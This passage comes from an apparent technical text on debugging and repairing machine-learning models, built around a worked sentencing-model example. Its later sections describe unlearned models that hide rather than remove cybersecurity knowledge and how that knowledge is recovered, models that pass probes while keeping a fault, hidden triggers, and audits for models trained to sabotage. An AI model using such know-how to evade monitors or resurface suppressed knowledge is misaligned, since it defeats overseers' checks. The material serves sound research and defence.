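An instruction is even easier to try. The engineer might tell the model to treat the guidance as one consideration among several. She doesn't need to know where in the network the guidance acts, but the instruction may not produce a slope of 1/3. The output is 39 months if the instruction halves *w*, and 24 if it makes the model ignore the guidance. She has to measure the slope again, on files with different gaps between the guidance and the facts.

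Instructions can also backfire, as they did in some of the earlier tests for bias. When Zavattari and colleagues told Qwen2.5-3B not to ask unnecessary questions, the number of times a simulated supervisor had to intervene rose in all three runs, from 67 to 80, from 65 to 66 and from 72 to 82.

Even so, prompting is worth trying before more elaborate methods. Orgad and colleagues note that prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed interpretability-based methods on AxBench, a benchmark for controlling language models.

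### Steering the activations

Steering changes an activation while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. If *a* is the activation and *d* is a direction of length 1 that represents some feature, the three common versions are

*a* + α*d* (add a fixed amount),

*a* − (*a* · *d*)*d* (remove the feature),

*a* − (1 − *s*)(*a* · *d*)*d* (scale the feature by *s*).

The engineer must know which direction to apply, at which layer, and how strongly. She also needs to know exactly what the direction represents, because similar quantities require different repairs. Suppose the sentencing model has a unit that represents the gap between the guidance and the facts, here 36 months. Later layers multiply this gap by 5/6 and add the resulting 30 months to the 24. Scaling the unit by 0.4 reduces the added time to 12 months, which brings the total to the intended 36. When the guidance agrees with the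 facts, the gap is zero and scaling it changes nothing.

Now suppose the unit holds the guidance figure itself, so that the output is *f*/6 + 5*g*/6. Scaling this unit by 0.4 reduces the guidance figure from 60 to 24 and the output to 24 months, which is too low. Scaling it by 0.64 gives the intended 36 months, but a defendant whose facts and guidance both warrant 24 months would then get 16.8.

Zavattari and colleagues measured the side effects of a steering repair. They gave each agent a list of three items and a request, such as to send the draft addressed to Sam. If only one item matched, the agent should have acted, but Qwen2.5-3B asked which one the user meant in 84% of such cases. The researchers trained one linear probe to detect whether the request was ambiguous and another to detect whether the model was about to ask. In four of the five models they studied, the first probe was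 usually right even when the model asked unnecessarily. In the two models where they tried changing what this probe read, the change had almost no effect on the decision, so improving those models' ability to detect ambiguity would not have corrected the error.

They steered along the second probe's direction instead, and only when the probes disagreed, that is, when the request looked clear but the model was about to ask for clarification. The table shows the results for Qwen in three runs of 200 requests each, half of them ambiguous.

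| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors | 91, 86, 95 | 24, 17, 16 |
| Ambiguous requests on which the model acted without asking | 8, 6, 5 | 11, 8, 9 |

The model also asked 2 to 4 fewer legitimate questions out of about 93. Its score on a test of general ability didn't change, but that test had only 12 questions. This is a good result for such a small intervention, although some of the remaining errors are worse than an unnecessary question, which wastes a few seconds, because the wrong draft may go to a client.

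Sandoval (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool*, describes a similar repair for models that write insecure code. The model could explain the vulnerability it had just written, so missing knowledge was not the cause. Steering at the layer where security information lost its influence, with a separate vector for each type of vulnerability, reduced insecure code by up to 74%. Sandoval warns that such repairs can drift or be evaded, and that not every fault will be confined to one layer.

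### When the repair must be conditional

Steering a model on every input can introduce as many errors as it corrects. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied mathematical solutions whose only error is one wrong plus or minus sign. They found a direction that pushes the model towards writing a minus and subtracted it. On calculus problems held back for testing, this reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B, but it also reversed the minus sign in all 24 correct calculus solutions that had one. The direction represented the minus sign rather than the error, so subtracting it could not correct the wrong signs without also changing the right ones.

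The sentencing model has the same problem if a law sets a binding minimum of 60 months. Scaling the contribution by 0.4 still gives 36 months, which is now unlawful. The unrepaired model's sentence of 54 months was already 6 months too short, and the repaired model's is 24 months too short. The table compares several repairs, with all figures in months.

| Repair | Facts 24, advisory guidance 60 | Facts 24, advisory guidance 24 | Facts 24, binding minimum 60 |
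|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 24 | 54 |
| Delete the document | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Subtract a fixed 18 months | 36 | 6 | 36 |
| Scale the guidance figure by 0.64 | 36 | 16.8 | 36 |
| Scale the gap by 0.4 | 36 | 24 | 36 |
| Scale the gap by 0.4, then enforce any binding minimum | 36 | 24 | 60 |

If the engineer tested only the original complaint, shown in the first column of results, the last four rows would all look correct. Only the final row is right in every column. Switching the steering off when a minimum applies isn't enough, because the model would go back to 54. The simplest solution is ordinary code that raises any sentence below the minimum, but something still has to determine whether the 60 is advice or law. If the engineer uses a probe for this, the repair will be only as reliable as the probe. Zavattari and colleagues note a similar weakness in their own method, since an input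 designed to fool the ambiguity probe would make the agent act when it should ask.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Some faults call for removing a feature entirely. Marks and colleagues developed a method called SHIFT for classifiers that rely on something they should ignore. It has four steps:

1. Find the sparse autoencoder features that contribute most to the classifier's answers.
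2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier's final layer on the original data.

They tested it on professional biographies. The classifier had to distinguish professors from nurses, but every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. The labels didn't show whether it should learn profession or gender, and it mostly learned gender. In Pythia-70M, a person judged 55 of the 67 features in the circuit irrelevant, some because they promoted language associated with women. In Gemma-2-2B, the figure was 43 of 46.

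Marks and colleagues then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The "worst group" is whichever of these four groups the classifier got wrong most often. A classifier that ignores gender should predict it correctly only about 50% of the time.

| Model and repair | Profession correct | Gender predicted | Worst group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
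| Pythia, SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia, SHIFT and retrained final layer | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemma, original | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemma, SHIFT | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemma, SHIFT and retrained final layer | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |

The retrained classifiers predicted profession about as accurately as classifiers trained on the balanced data, which scored 93.0% and 95.0%. Zeroing random features had almost no effect. This repair is one of the clearest cases in which reading a model's features made possible a correction that its training labels could not. Before the final retraining, however, removing the gender features from Gemma also removed some information that the classifier needed to predict profession.

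SHIFT needs a trained autoencoder and someone who can reliably judge what is relevant. Those judgments are fairly easy when the task is to choose between two professions. In the sentencing case, a reviewer would rightly judge the guidance relevant and keep it, so the model would still rely on it too much.

### Correcting a value in a concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model is designed to be corrected. One part predicts values for a list of concepts that people have chosen, and another part predicts the answer from those values alone. A user who sees a wrong value can replace it, and the model then recalculates the answer.

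The idea predates modern deep learning, and *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it for neural networks. One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3. The model first predicted ten things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Its typical error was 0.42 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. When the researchers replaced two of the predicted concepts with radiologists' readings, the error fell to about 0.3. No radiologist worked with the model, so the result shows the effect of accurate corrections, but not how well a doctor would choose them.

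Correction can fail if training gives too little weight to the concepts. In one version of the model, Koh and colleagues gave the grade much more weight than the concepts during training. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its predicted grades slightly less accurate, because the concept units no longer quite represented the concepts they were named for.

Suppose the sentencing model had a bottleneck with two concepts, the sentence the facts warrant and the recommended sentence. The table shows what happens when a lawyer corrects the first concept to 24 months.

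| Fault | Facts as the model reads them | Weight on guidance | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance distorts the reading of the facts | 51 | 1/3 | 54 | 36 |
| Facts misread, and guidance overweighted | 48 | 1/2 | 54 | 42 |
| Guidance overweighted | 24 | 5/6 | 54 | 54 |

The correction fully repairs only the first fault. In the last row, both concepts are already right, so the lawyer has nothing to correct. The engineer has to change how the second part of the model combines the concepts.

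Koh and colleagues' corrections also apply to one case at a time. Later researchers looked for ways to edit the second part itself, so that a single repair would affect every case. This is easier if people can read that part. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that designers often leave the second part as a black box, or else simplify it and lose accuracy. It proposes copying that part's behaviour into small decision trees, which a user can follow when deciding what to correct.

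The main drawback is that someone must choose the concepts and label the training data with them. Marks and colleagues adapted the approach to existing language models by scoring each biography against a list of concepts. On the same test as SHIFT, the adapted method predicted profession with 83.3% accuracy for Pythia and 90.2% for Gemma. It beat SHIFT on Gemma before the final layer was retrained, but not afterwards. A list of legally relevant concepts for a sentencing tool is easier to imagine than a list for most uses of a language model, though a case may always depend on something missing from the list.

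### Editing the weights

Editing the weights makes a repair permanent, so activations don't have to be changed on each run. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which is designed to change single facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands.

They began by locating facts with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. It compares three runs:

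1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle".
2. It reads the same text with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. It repeats the noisy run, but the researchers restore one activation from the clean run and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one middle-layer activation at the last word of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward modules seemed to be responsible for most of this recovery, so Meng and colleagues edited those modules' weights.

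ROME treats a weight matrix *W* in such a module as a memory that maps keys to values. The key *k* represents the subject, averaged over several contexts. The method searches for a value *v* that makes the model give the new answer without changing its general description of the subject. It then replaces *W* with

*W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / [(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*].

The new matrix maps *k* exactly to *v*. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it ensures that the edit changes other memories as little as possible. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 99.6%, so ROME's main claimed advantage is that its edits also work when the prompt is reworded and don't change answers about other subjects.

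The sentencing model shows why an edit needs to protect other memories. Suppose its weights on the facts and the guidance, 1/6 and 5/6, are a tiny matrix with the key (24, 60). The smallest change that produces 36 months sets the weights to about 0.06 and 0.57, but a defendant whose facts and guidance both warrant 24 months would then get 15.3. If the engineer also requires the edit to preserve every case in which the facts and guidance warrant the same sentence, the weights must add up to 1, and the only solution is the intended model's weights, 2/3 and 1/3. She needs only one corrected case to find them because she protected the right cases. However, no choice of these two weights can handle the binding minimum, because the inputs are 24 and 60 whether the 60 is advice or law.

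Other weight edits erase information. In *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov describes removing memorised personal details by translating individual neurons into the words they promote, lowering the scores of the unwanted words, and writing the result back into the weights. He adds that interpretability has so far mostly dealt with simple tasks and small models. Over-reliance also differs from a stored fact because it depends on the whole context, and Zavattari and colleagues argue that methods such as ROME don't transfer to behaviour of that kind.

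### Whether location tells an engineer where to edit

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit by finding where the model seemed to store its facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this was necessary. The researchers traced 652 facts that the model GPT-J could reproduce, then edited each one at several different layers. If a fact's location were a good guide to where to edit, edits should have worked best at the layers where tracing had found the fact.

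The tracing results did little to predict which edits would succeed. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made in this model, edits were slightly less successful when tracing effects were stronger. Many facts seemed to be stored well outside the layers that engineers normally edit, yet editing the usual layers still worked.

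Part of the explanation is probably that ROME works at almost any layer. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But the finding also held for other editing methods, and for measures of whether the edit carried over to rewordings and left related facts unchanged. Hase and colleagues also tried several versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy input, which is almost the same task as tracing. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in edit success.

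Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. An edit at one layer can then override information that the model adds at another. On this view, tracing can correctly locate the information without identifying the best place to change it.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers had been locating the wrong components. Tracing measures each component's effect on the final answer, so it tends to pick components that extract a fact and put it into words. Editing those components may therefore leave the old fact in the model, where a differently worded question can still bring it out. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the layers that first retrieve the fact. For questions about which sport an athlete plays, these were the layers where a probe became much better at identifying the sport.

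They fine-tuned only those layers to change the answers, in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. These edits held up better on multiple-choice questions than edits guided by tracing or edits to the whole model. They were also harder to undo by retraining the model on half of the original facts. Edits guided by tracing often did no better than edits made without knowing where to edit, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. This is good evidence that knowing where to edit can help, but the engineer has to understand what each stage of the computation does, which is unusually easy for facts about athletes.

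It is also unsafe to work backwards from a successful edit to the location of an error. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated an experiment that made a 7-billion-weight model more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With the original steering method, heads chosen by probes worked far better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edit, 16 random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. Of 24 random heads tested singly, five were each enough on their own. Location seems to have mattered only when the edit wasn't optimised. An engineer who just wants a repair may therefore not need to find the right location, though optimising the edit requires examples of good and bad answers.

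Agarwal and colleagues found that a crude edit such as steering can also fail in what looks like the right place. The five models they studied settled on a plus or minus sign mostly in the last quarter of their layers. Phi-4 was the most consistent, doing so for 97% of its errors on one task and 100% on the other. Yet steering reversed only about 4% of Phi-4's wrong minus signs, compared with 93% for the best combination of model and task. They had predicted this failure before scoring the final test. They conclude that finding the location does not mean that steering there will work.

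That conclusion depends on what counts as a location. The last quarter of Phi-4 is ten layers, and about 15 layers contributed to writing the sign. By a stricter standard, Phi-4's sign was the least localised of the five. An engineer should therefore check how concentrated a computation is as well as where it happens. Phi-4 also scored its chosen sign above the alternative by an unusually wide margin, which made the choice harder to overturn.

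Zavattari and colleagues made the most direct comparison of local and general weight edits. They trained small additions to the weights on the same corrections, either in only the layers where steering had worked or throughout the network. To pass, an edit had to at least halve the supervisor's interventions and total workload, lose no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions, and leave general ability nearly unchanged.

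| Model | Edit to the located layers | Edit to all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed 3 of 3 runs | Passed 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | Passed 0 of 1 | Passed 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Passed 0 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Passed 0 of 3 | Passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |

Locating the decision clearly helped in Qwen, where the general edit suppressed too many legitimate questions, but the general edit was safer in the other models. The researchers wrote down two rules for predicting which edit would work better, and both failed on new models. They had located the decision in all five models, so a good location was evidently not enough to guarantee a better edit.

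Their further tests on gemma suggest one reason. The model could not learn the corrections when they edited only 3 layers. When they edited 8 or 12, it learned never to ask, so it stopped asking necessary questions as well as unnecessary ones. It learned to act on clear requests and keep asking about ambiguous ones only when they edited 18 of its 26 layers. A narrow edit to the sentencing model could fail in the same way, by teaching it to discount every 60 it reads, including those set by law.

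## Correcting the model by retraining, and checking the repair

A correction made after training lasts only until someone retrains the model on the same records, because the model will then learn to over-rely on the guidance again. For a lasting repair, the engineer has to change the training cases or the formula that scores the model's attempts.

### Changing the training cases

The model learned *w* = 5/6 from six cases with a 10-month gap, in which five judges followed the guidance and one ignored it. The engineer can use influence functions to find candidate cases to change, but still has to decide how to change them. The table shows *w* and the original defendant's sentence after retraining on several altered versions of the data. In a "correctly decided" case, the judge moved a third of the way towards the guidance.

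| Change to the six cases | *w* after retraining | Sentence in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5/6 | 54 |
| Delete four "followed" cases | 1/2 | 42 |
| Delete all five "followed" cases | 0 | 24 |
| Rewrite three "followed" cases as "ignored" | 1/3 | 36 |
| Give the "ignored" case ten times its weight | 1/3 | 36 |
| Add one correctly decided case with a 36-month gap | 0.49 | 41.7 |
| Add ten such cases | 0.36 | 36.8 |
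| Add any number of cases with no gap | 5/6 | 54 |

Deletion, the obvious repair, can't produce the intended *w* of 1/3 here. Deleting four of the five "followed" cases leaves one judge of each kind, which makes *w* 1/2, and deleting the fifth makes it 0. The model may also have learned something useful from the deleted cases, such as how to read the facts of a burglary.

Giving the "ignored" case ten times its weight works because 5/(5 + 10) = 1/3. Rewriting three cases leaves two "followed" cases out of six, which is also 1/3. But both repairs reach the right answer by averaging wrong ones, because every judge in the data still adds either 10 months or nothing. If the training objective penalised the absolute size of each error, the model would learn the median, and either repair would reduce *w* to zero. Relabelling all six cases with the proper addition of 3⅓ months gives 1/3 under both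 objectives, but someone has to decide the proper sentence in every case.

Reweighting also depends on the model being unable to fit all the cases. A single *w* cannot match both kinds of judge, so training produces a compromise that depends on the cases' weights. A large network might memorise all six cases from incidental details such as the defendants' names. It would then have no error on any of them, so changing their weights would not change the model.

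Adding cases is usually the better repair, provided the guidance and the proper sentence differ widely in them. One correctly decided case with a 36-month gap lowers *w* to 0.49, while one with a 10-month gap lowers it only to 0.76. The old cases still pull *w* upward, so it approaches 1/3 without reaching it. New cases can also teach the model distinctions that no reweighting of the old ones could, such as the difference between advisory guidance and a binding minimum.

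### Penalising reliance on an input

The engineer can also add a penalty to the training objective instead of changing the data. In an early example, *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalised a model's input gradients, in some experiments using an expert's annotations of which inputs should not matter. The resulting models generalised much better when test conditions differed from training conditions.

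In the constructed case, the gradient for the guidance is *w*, so the new objective is

average of ½(10*w* − *y*)² + ½λ*w*²,

where *y* is again the months the judge added and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best *w* is now 83.3/(100 + λ), which equals 1/3 when λ is 150. That value suits only these six cases. If all the gaps had been 20 months, the same penalty would have left *w* at 0.61.

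This penalty pulls *w* towards zero, which is the right target for an irrelevant input but not for guidance. Replacing *w*² with (*w* − 1/3)² corrects this, because a stronger penalty then brings *w* closer to 1/3 and can't overshoot. Either version controls the slope only at the training cases, so a model could be flat at each of them and still jump sharply in between.

More recent work penalises a model's explanations using terms that are easier for people to specify. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) train image models so that their relevance maps match the parts of an object that other AI models have marked as meaningful. This reduces reliance on backgrounds, but a mask indicates only which part of the input a model should use, and a sentencing model already uses the right document.

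### When the model finds a substitute

Suppose the file also contains the usual past sentence for the charge, and in all six cases it equals the guidance. The model can now learn

*f* + *w*(*g* − *f*) + *v*(*u* − *f*),

where *u* is the usual sentence and *v* is its weight. The six cases determine only the total, *w* + *v* = 5/6. A penalty on *w* costs nothing if *w* is zero and *v* is 5/6, so training will settle there.

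The defendant still gets 54 months, but editing the guidance alone no longer changes the sentence, so the engineer might conclude that the model now ignores the guidance completely. As with the scorecard, she has to change both figures together to see the full 5/6. Removing the guidance document from the training files would have the same result, because the usual sentence would take its place.

She can prevent this substitution by penalising the combined slope or by adding correctly decided cases in which the two figures disagree. But a real case file may contain many other substitutes, such as the prosecutor's request or the name of the charge, and she can't list them all in advance.

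### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced Deep Feature Reweighting, a repair that takes much less computation. It assumes that a network already learns valid features along with spurious ones in ordinary training, but that its last layer weighs them badly. The engineer freezes the other layers and retrains the last one on a small dataset in which every group is equally common. For the horse classifier that relied on a source tag, the dataset would contain equal numbers of horse images with the tag, horse images without it, other images with it, and other images without it.

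Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) later applied last-layer retraining to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* The method could improve accuracy on the group where the models were least accurate, but the models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

The sentencing model whose reading of the facts drifts towards the guidance shows one way a good last layer can fall short. Its last layer receives an estimate of 51 months and guidance of 60, and weights them by 2/3 and 1/3 to get 54. Retraining only that layer can give the right answer by changing the weights to 8/3 and −5/3, which gives 136 − 100 = 36. These weights are correct for every file in which the estimate drifts by exactly three-quarters. However, a random error of 3 months in the estimate now changes the sentence by 8 months, where it used to change it by 2.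 Balanced groups are also the wrong target here, because equal numbers of "followed" and "ignored" cases give a *w* of 1/2.

### Using internal features during training

Two methods from 2025 modify a model's activations during fine-tuning to keep it from learning a trait that the engineer can identify inside the network but can't easily remove from the data.

*Concept ablation fine-tuning* removes the direction for an unwanted concept from the activations throughout training, but the finished model runs without the ablation. Suppose the sentencing model starts with the intended *w* of 1/3, and its developers fine-tune it on the six cases with the gap between guidance and facts ablated. Training can't change *w*, because the gap is always zero. But the judges still added 8.3 months on average, and if the model can add a constant to every sentence, it will learn to add 8.3 months. The defendant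 then gets 24 + 12 + 8.3 = 44.3 months. Someone whose facts and guidance both warrant 24 months gets 32.3, an error the original model didn't make.

*Preventive steering* does the opposite and adds the unwanted direction during training. The direction is a *persona vector*, which represents a character trait such as malice. To compute one, researchers ask a model the same questions under an "evil" system prompt and a "helpful" one, then subtract the average activations:

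*e* = average of *h*(evil) − average of *h*(helpful).

One method replaces each activation *h* at the chosen layer with *h* + α*e*, but only during fine-tuning. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model then doesn't need to shift in the direction *e* to fit the data. In the six cases, the equivalent is adding a fixed 5 months to every output during training. The model then has to supply only 3.3 of the average 8.3 months, so it learns *w* = 1/3. The strength matters because adding the whole 8.3 months would teach the model to ignore the guidance.

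In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) independently tested preventive steering. They fine-tuned models on four collections of bad answers, about code, law, medicine and security. Such training normally makes a model misbehave more broadly. They also checked whether the models could still learn harmless tasks and write coherently. Preventive steering was very effective at stopping general misbehaviour in ordinary fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, however, it could stop the model from learning the task at all, perhaps because a model steered towards malice seldom produces answers that earn a reward.

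The best method overall used no internal features. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in ordinary question-and-answer examples, chosen with the score

*s* = (*L*_misaligned − *L*_aligned) / (*L*_aligned + ε),

where each *L* is a model's average loss on the answer and ε is a small constant that keeps unusually low losses from dominating the ranking. A high score marks an answer that a well-behaved model finds likely and a deliberately misaligned one finds unlikely. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the researchers filtered those out. Randomly chosen examples worked much less well. An engineer should probably try well-chosen data before a persona vector, though this method requires a misaligned model to compare against.

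### How to check a repair

The engineer first reruns the model on the original file, and it should now give 36 months. A correct answer proves little if that file was among the retraining cases, because the model may have memorised it.

She then needs variants the model wasn't trained on, with other offences, other gaps, and "five years" in place of "60 months". In some, the guidance should be lower than the facts warrant. If the facts warrant 60 months and the guidance recommends 24, the faulty model gives 30 and the intended one gives 48. A model that had only learned to shorten sentences would pass every test with harsh guidance but fail this one. She should measure the slope in each variant, with and without editing the likely substitutes.

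The guidance must also still count. A slope of zero is as much a failure as 5/6, and a binding minimum must still bind.

Standard benchmarks are not enough to check whether a model has kept its general ability. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues used steering to try to switch off hidden triggers in 16 models, and found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage to a model's written answers. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* reports that models trained to forget harmful material also lose harmless knowledge without a noticeable change in standard scores. It proposes testing for these losses with newly generated questions, some on subjects close to the removed material and some further away. For the sentencing model, the nearby subjects might include fines and parole.

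Finally, she should repeat whatever internal test located the fault. Suppose retraining left the old calculation in place and trained a late layer to subtract half the gap. The model would then output 24 + 30 − 18 = 36. Its outputs would be correct for every file, so testing them could not reveal that the old calculation remained, but a probe on a middle layer would still read 54. Later fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose could weaken the late layer's correction and bring the 54 months back.

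### Hidden knowledge after unlearning

Research on *machine unlearning* suggests that such arrangements are common. The goal of unlearning is to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as instructions for hacking. Retraining from scratch without the data would achieve this exactly, but it is too expensive for large models, so developers usually fine-tune instead.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. They examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget the material behind WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news account, gives the figures. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to the 25% expected from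 guessing. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer was still the most probable on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

The knowledge was hidden in two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggered a disruption of the internal calculation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way. In other models, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers, and then late changes suppressed it. In these models, a group of neurons that are active on all text had become stronger, typically by a factor of 3 to 50.

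Experiments that changed the models' activations support this account. In a few models, restoring several dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier activity brought back some of the right answers. With two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the right answer came first only 32 to 47% of the time, which looks more like real forgetting, but removing a single direction from the activations raised this to 72 to 84%.

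Earlier results had suggested the same. Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then tested them on others that the models could not infer from these. Accuracy on the other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used adversarial prompts on models that had passed a standard test of forgetting. They recovered information in 73 to 84% of attempts, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected model. But an AI judge decided what counted as recovery, and its decisions matched a human check in only seven of ten cases.

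*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) found that the unlearning methods RMU and TAR held up well against simple prompt attacks, while ELM did not. But TAR is one of the methods in which Shone and Dunlap found suppression near the output. Resistance to prompts shows that a user can't easily retrieve the knowledge, which may be enough for some purposes, but an attacker with the weights can do more than write prompts.

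Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, evaluated tests for forgetting. He taught two small models the birth cities of fictional people, then made some of them forget 48 of those people. For comparison, he trained models without those 48, and others in which only the upper layers could change during forgetting. These last models certainly still held the facts, because their lower layers hadn't changed.

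Ordinary questions could hardly distinguish the two groups, but linear probes could, and so could *relearning*, which measures how much fine-tuning on facts about half of the forgotten people improves accuracy on the other half. The two tests gave different results for real unlearning methods. Kaleem used a scale on which 0 is a model that was never taught the facts and 1 is a model that still retains them. For the method NPO on the larger model, a probe in the upper layers gave 0.01 to 0.11, while relearning gave 0.70 to 0.84. Apparently the probe could no longer read the facts, but something that made them easy to relearn remained in the model.

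A simpler warning sign was that every unlearned model gave the true birth city a far lower probability than the never-taught models did. With RMU, the probability was about 3,000 times lower. Lacking information about a person should not make a model rate the true city as especially unlikely. Some of the drop was general damage, since NPO also lowered the scores for people no model had learned about, but the scores fell further for the people whose information had been unlearned. In the sentencing case, the equivalent sign would be a repaired model that avoids 60 months even when the facts warrant it.

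These were small models with artificial facts added by fine-tuning. The results are probably too optimistic, because Deeb and Roger found evidence that tests on such facts overestimate how well unlearning works on knowledge from the original training.

The post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* offers an explanation. Most methods barely change the weights, and training can disconnect an answer from the output more easily than it can dismantle the structure that produces the answer. A little further training can then reconnect it. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) proposes training the model to give every option in a multiple-choice question the same probability. The resulting models refused more than 90% of the time, and their answers to probing questions were as uncertain as random guesses. That is a good behavioural result, but passing a relearning test would be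 stronger evidence that the knowledge had gone.

### Training against the tool

If the internal tests used to check a repair are also built into the training objective, the model may learn to satisfy the tests without correcting the error. Suppose a probe reads the gap between guidance and facts from one unit, and training penalises a high reading. If a second unit can carry the same information, training can move the entire 5/6 there, for the same reason that it moved the weight from the guidance to the usual past sentence. The probe then reads zero, but the sentence is still 54 months.

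*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* objects to training a model on the output of natural language autoencoders (NLAs), because a model rewarded for activations with harmless descriptions could learn to produce such activations without changing its behaviour. Current NLAs avoid the problem because the model under study stays frozen while the NLA learns to describe it. The essay predicts that someone will try training a model on NLA output within a year. Researchers have already begun to train on other internal signals, as in Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (2026), which aims to reduce hallucinations.

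Two results show that a model can pass an internal or explanatory test while keeping the fault. Slack and colleagues built a biased classifier whose LIME and SHAP explanations looked fair, and Kaleem's NPO models passed a probe test but relearned quickly. Neither result shows that training against a test causes this, since Slack and colleagues designed their classifier to mislead and Kaleem never trained against the probe. Kaleem's result is still a bad sign, because including a probe in the training objective would push a model much harder toward passing the probe while keeping the fault.

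Ross and colleagues trained models directly against a gradient-based explanation, and the models did better on new data. Models that had only learned to produce acceptable gradients should not have improved this way. But the models Ross and colleagues trained were far simpler than a modern language model, which can carry the same information in many more places.

The risk also depends on how training uses the tool. Preventive steering adds a direction that researchers found by examining activations, but it never rewards the model for a low reading, so it puts less pressure on the model to move the trait elsewhere. For a similar reason, using a probe to choose training cases is safer than penalising the probe's reading, though repeated rounds of selection could eventually have the same effect as the penalty.

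An engineer who trains against one tool should keep another out of training and use it only for the final check, just as she would hold back test cases. The two tools should work differently, such as a probe and a relearning test, because two probes on the same layer could fail together. A model's buyer can't arrange this, but *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* suggests asking the vendor whether its auditing tool's output has ever been part of a training signal.

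## Tests in which investigators look for planted faults

An engineer who uses a debugging tool on a real failure usually can't check the tool's answer, because she doesn't know the real cause. Researchers get around this by training a defect into a model, hiding it from the investigators, and counting how often the investigators find it.

### How such a test works

Suppose researchers take a sentencing model that gives the guidance its intended weight of 1/3 and fine-tune it until the weight is 5/6. They tell the investigators that the model has a fault, but not which one. They also decide what the investigators may use. The investigators might only be allowed to submit case files, or they might also get the model's weights, the training data and the tool under test.

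Half the investigators should work without the tool. If 12 of 20 find the fault with it and 9 of 20 find it without, the success rate is 15 percentage points higher with the tool. The standard error of that difference is about 16 points, so even forty investigators would be too few to show that the tool helped.

The researchers must also define success. An investigator has to report that the guidance affects the sentence too much, not just that it has an effect. Some of the models should have no planted fault, because otherwise an investigator who blamed the guidance every time would get a perfect score.

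Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included fault-free models when they tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audits would catch a saboteur. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. However, the test covered only five models, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage.

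### Early studies with people

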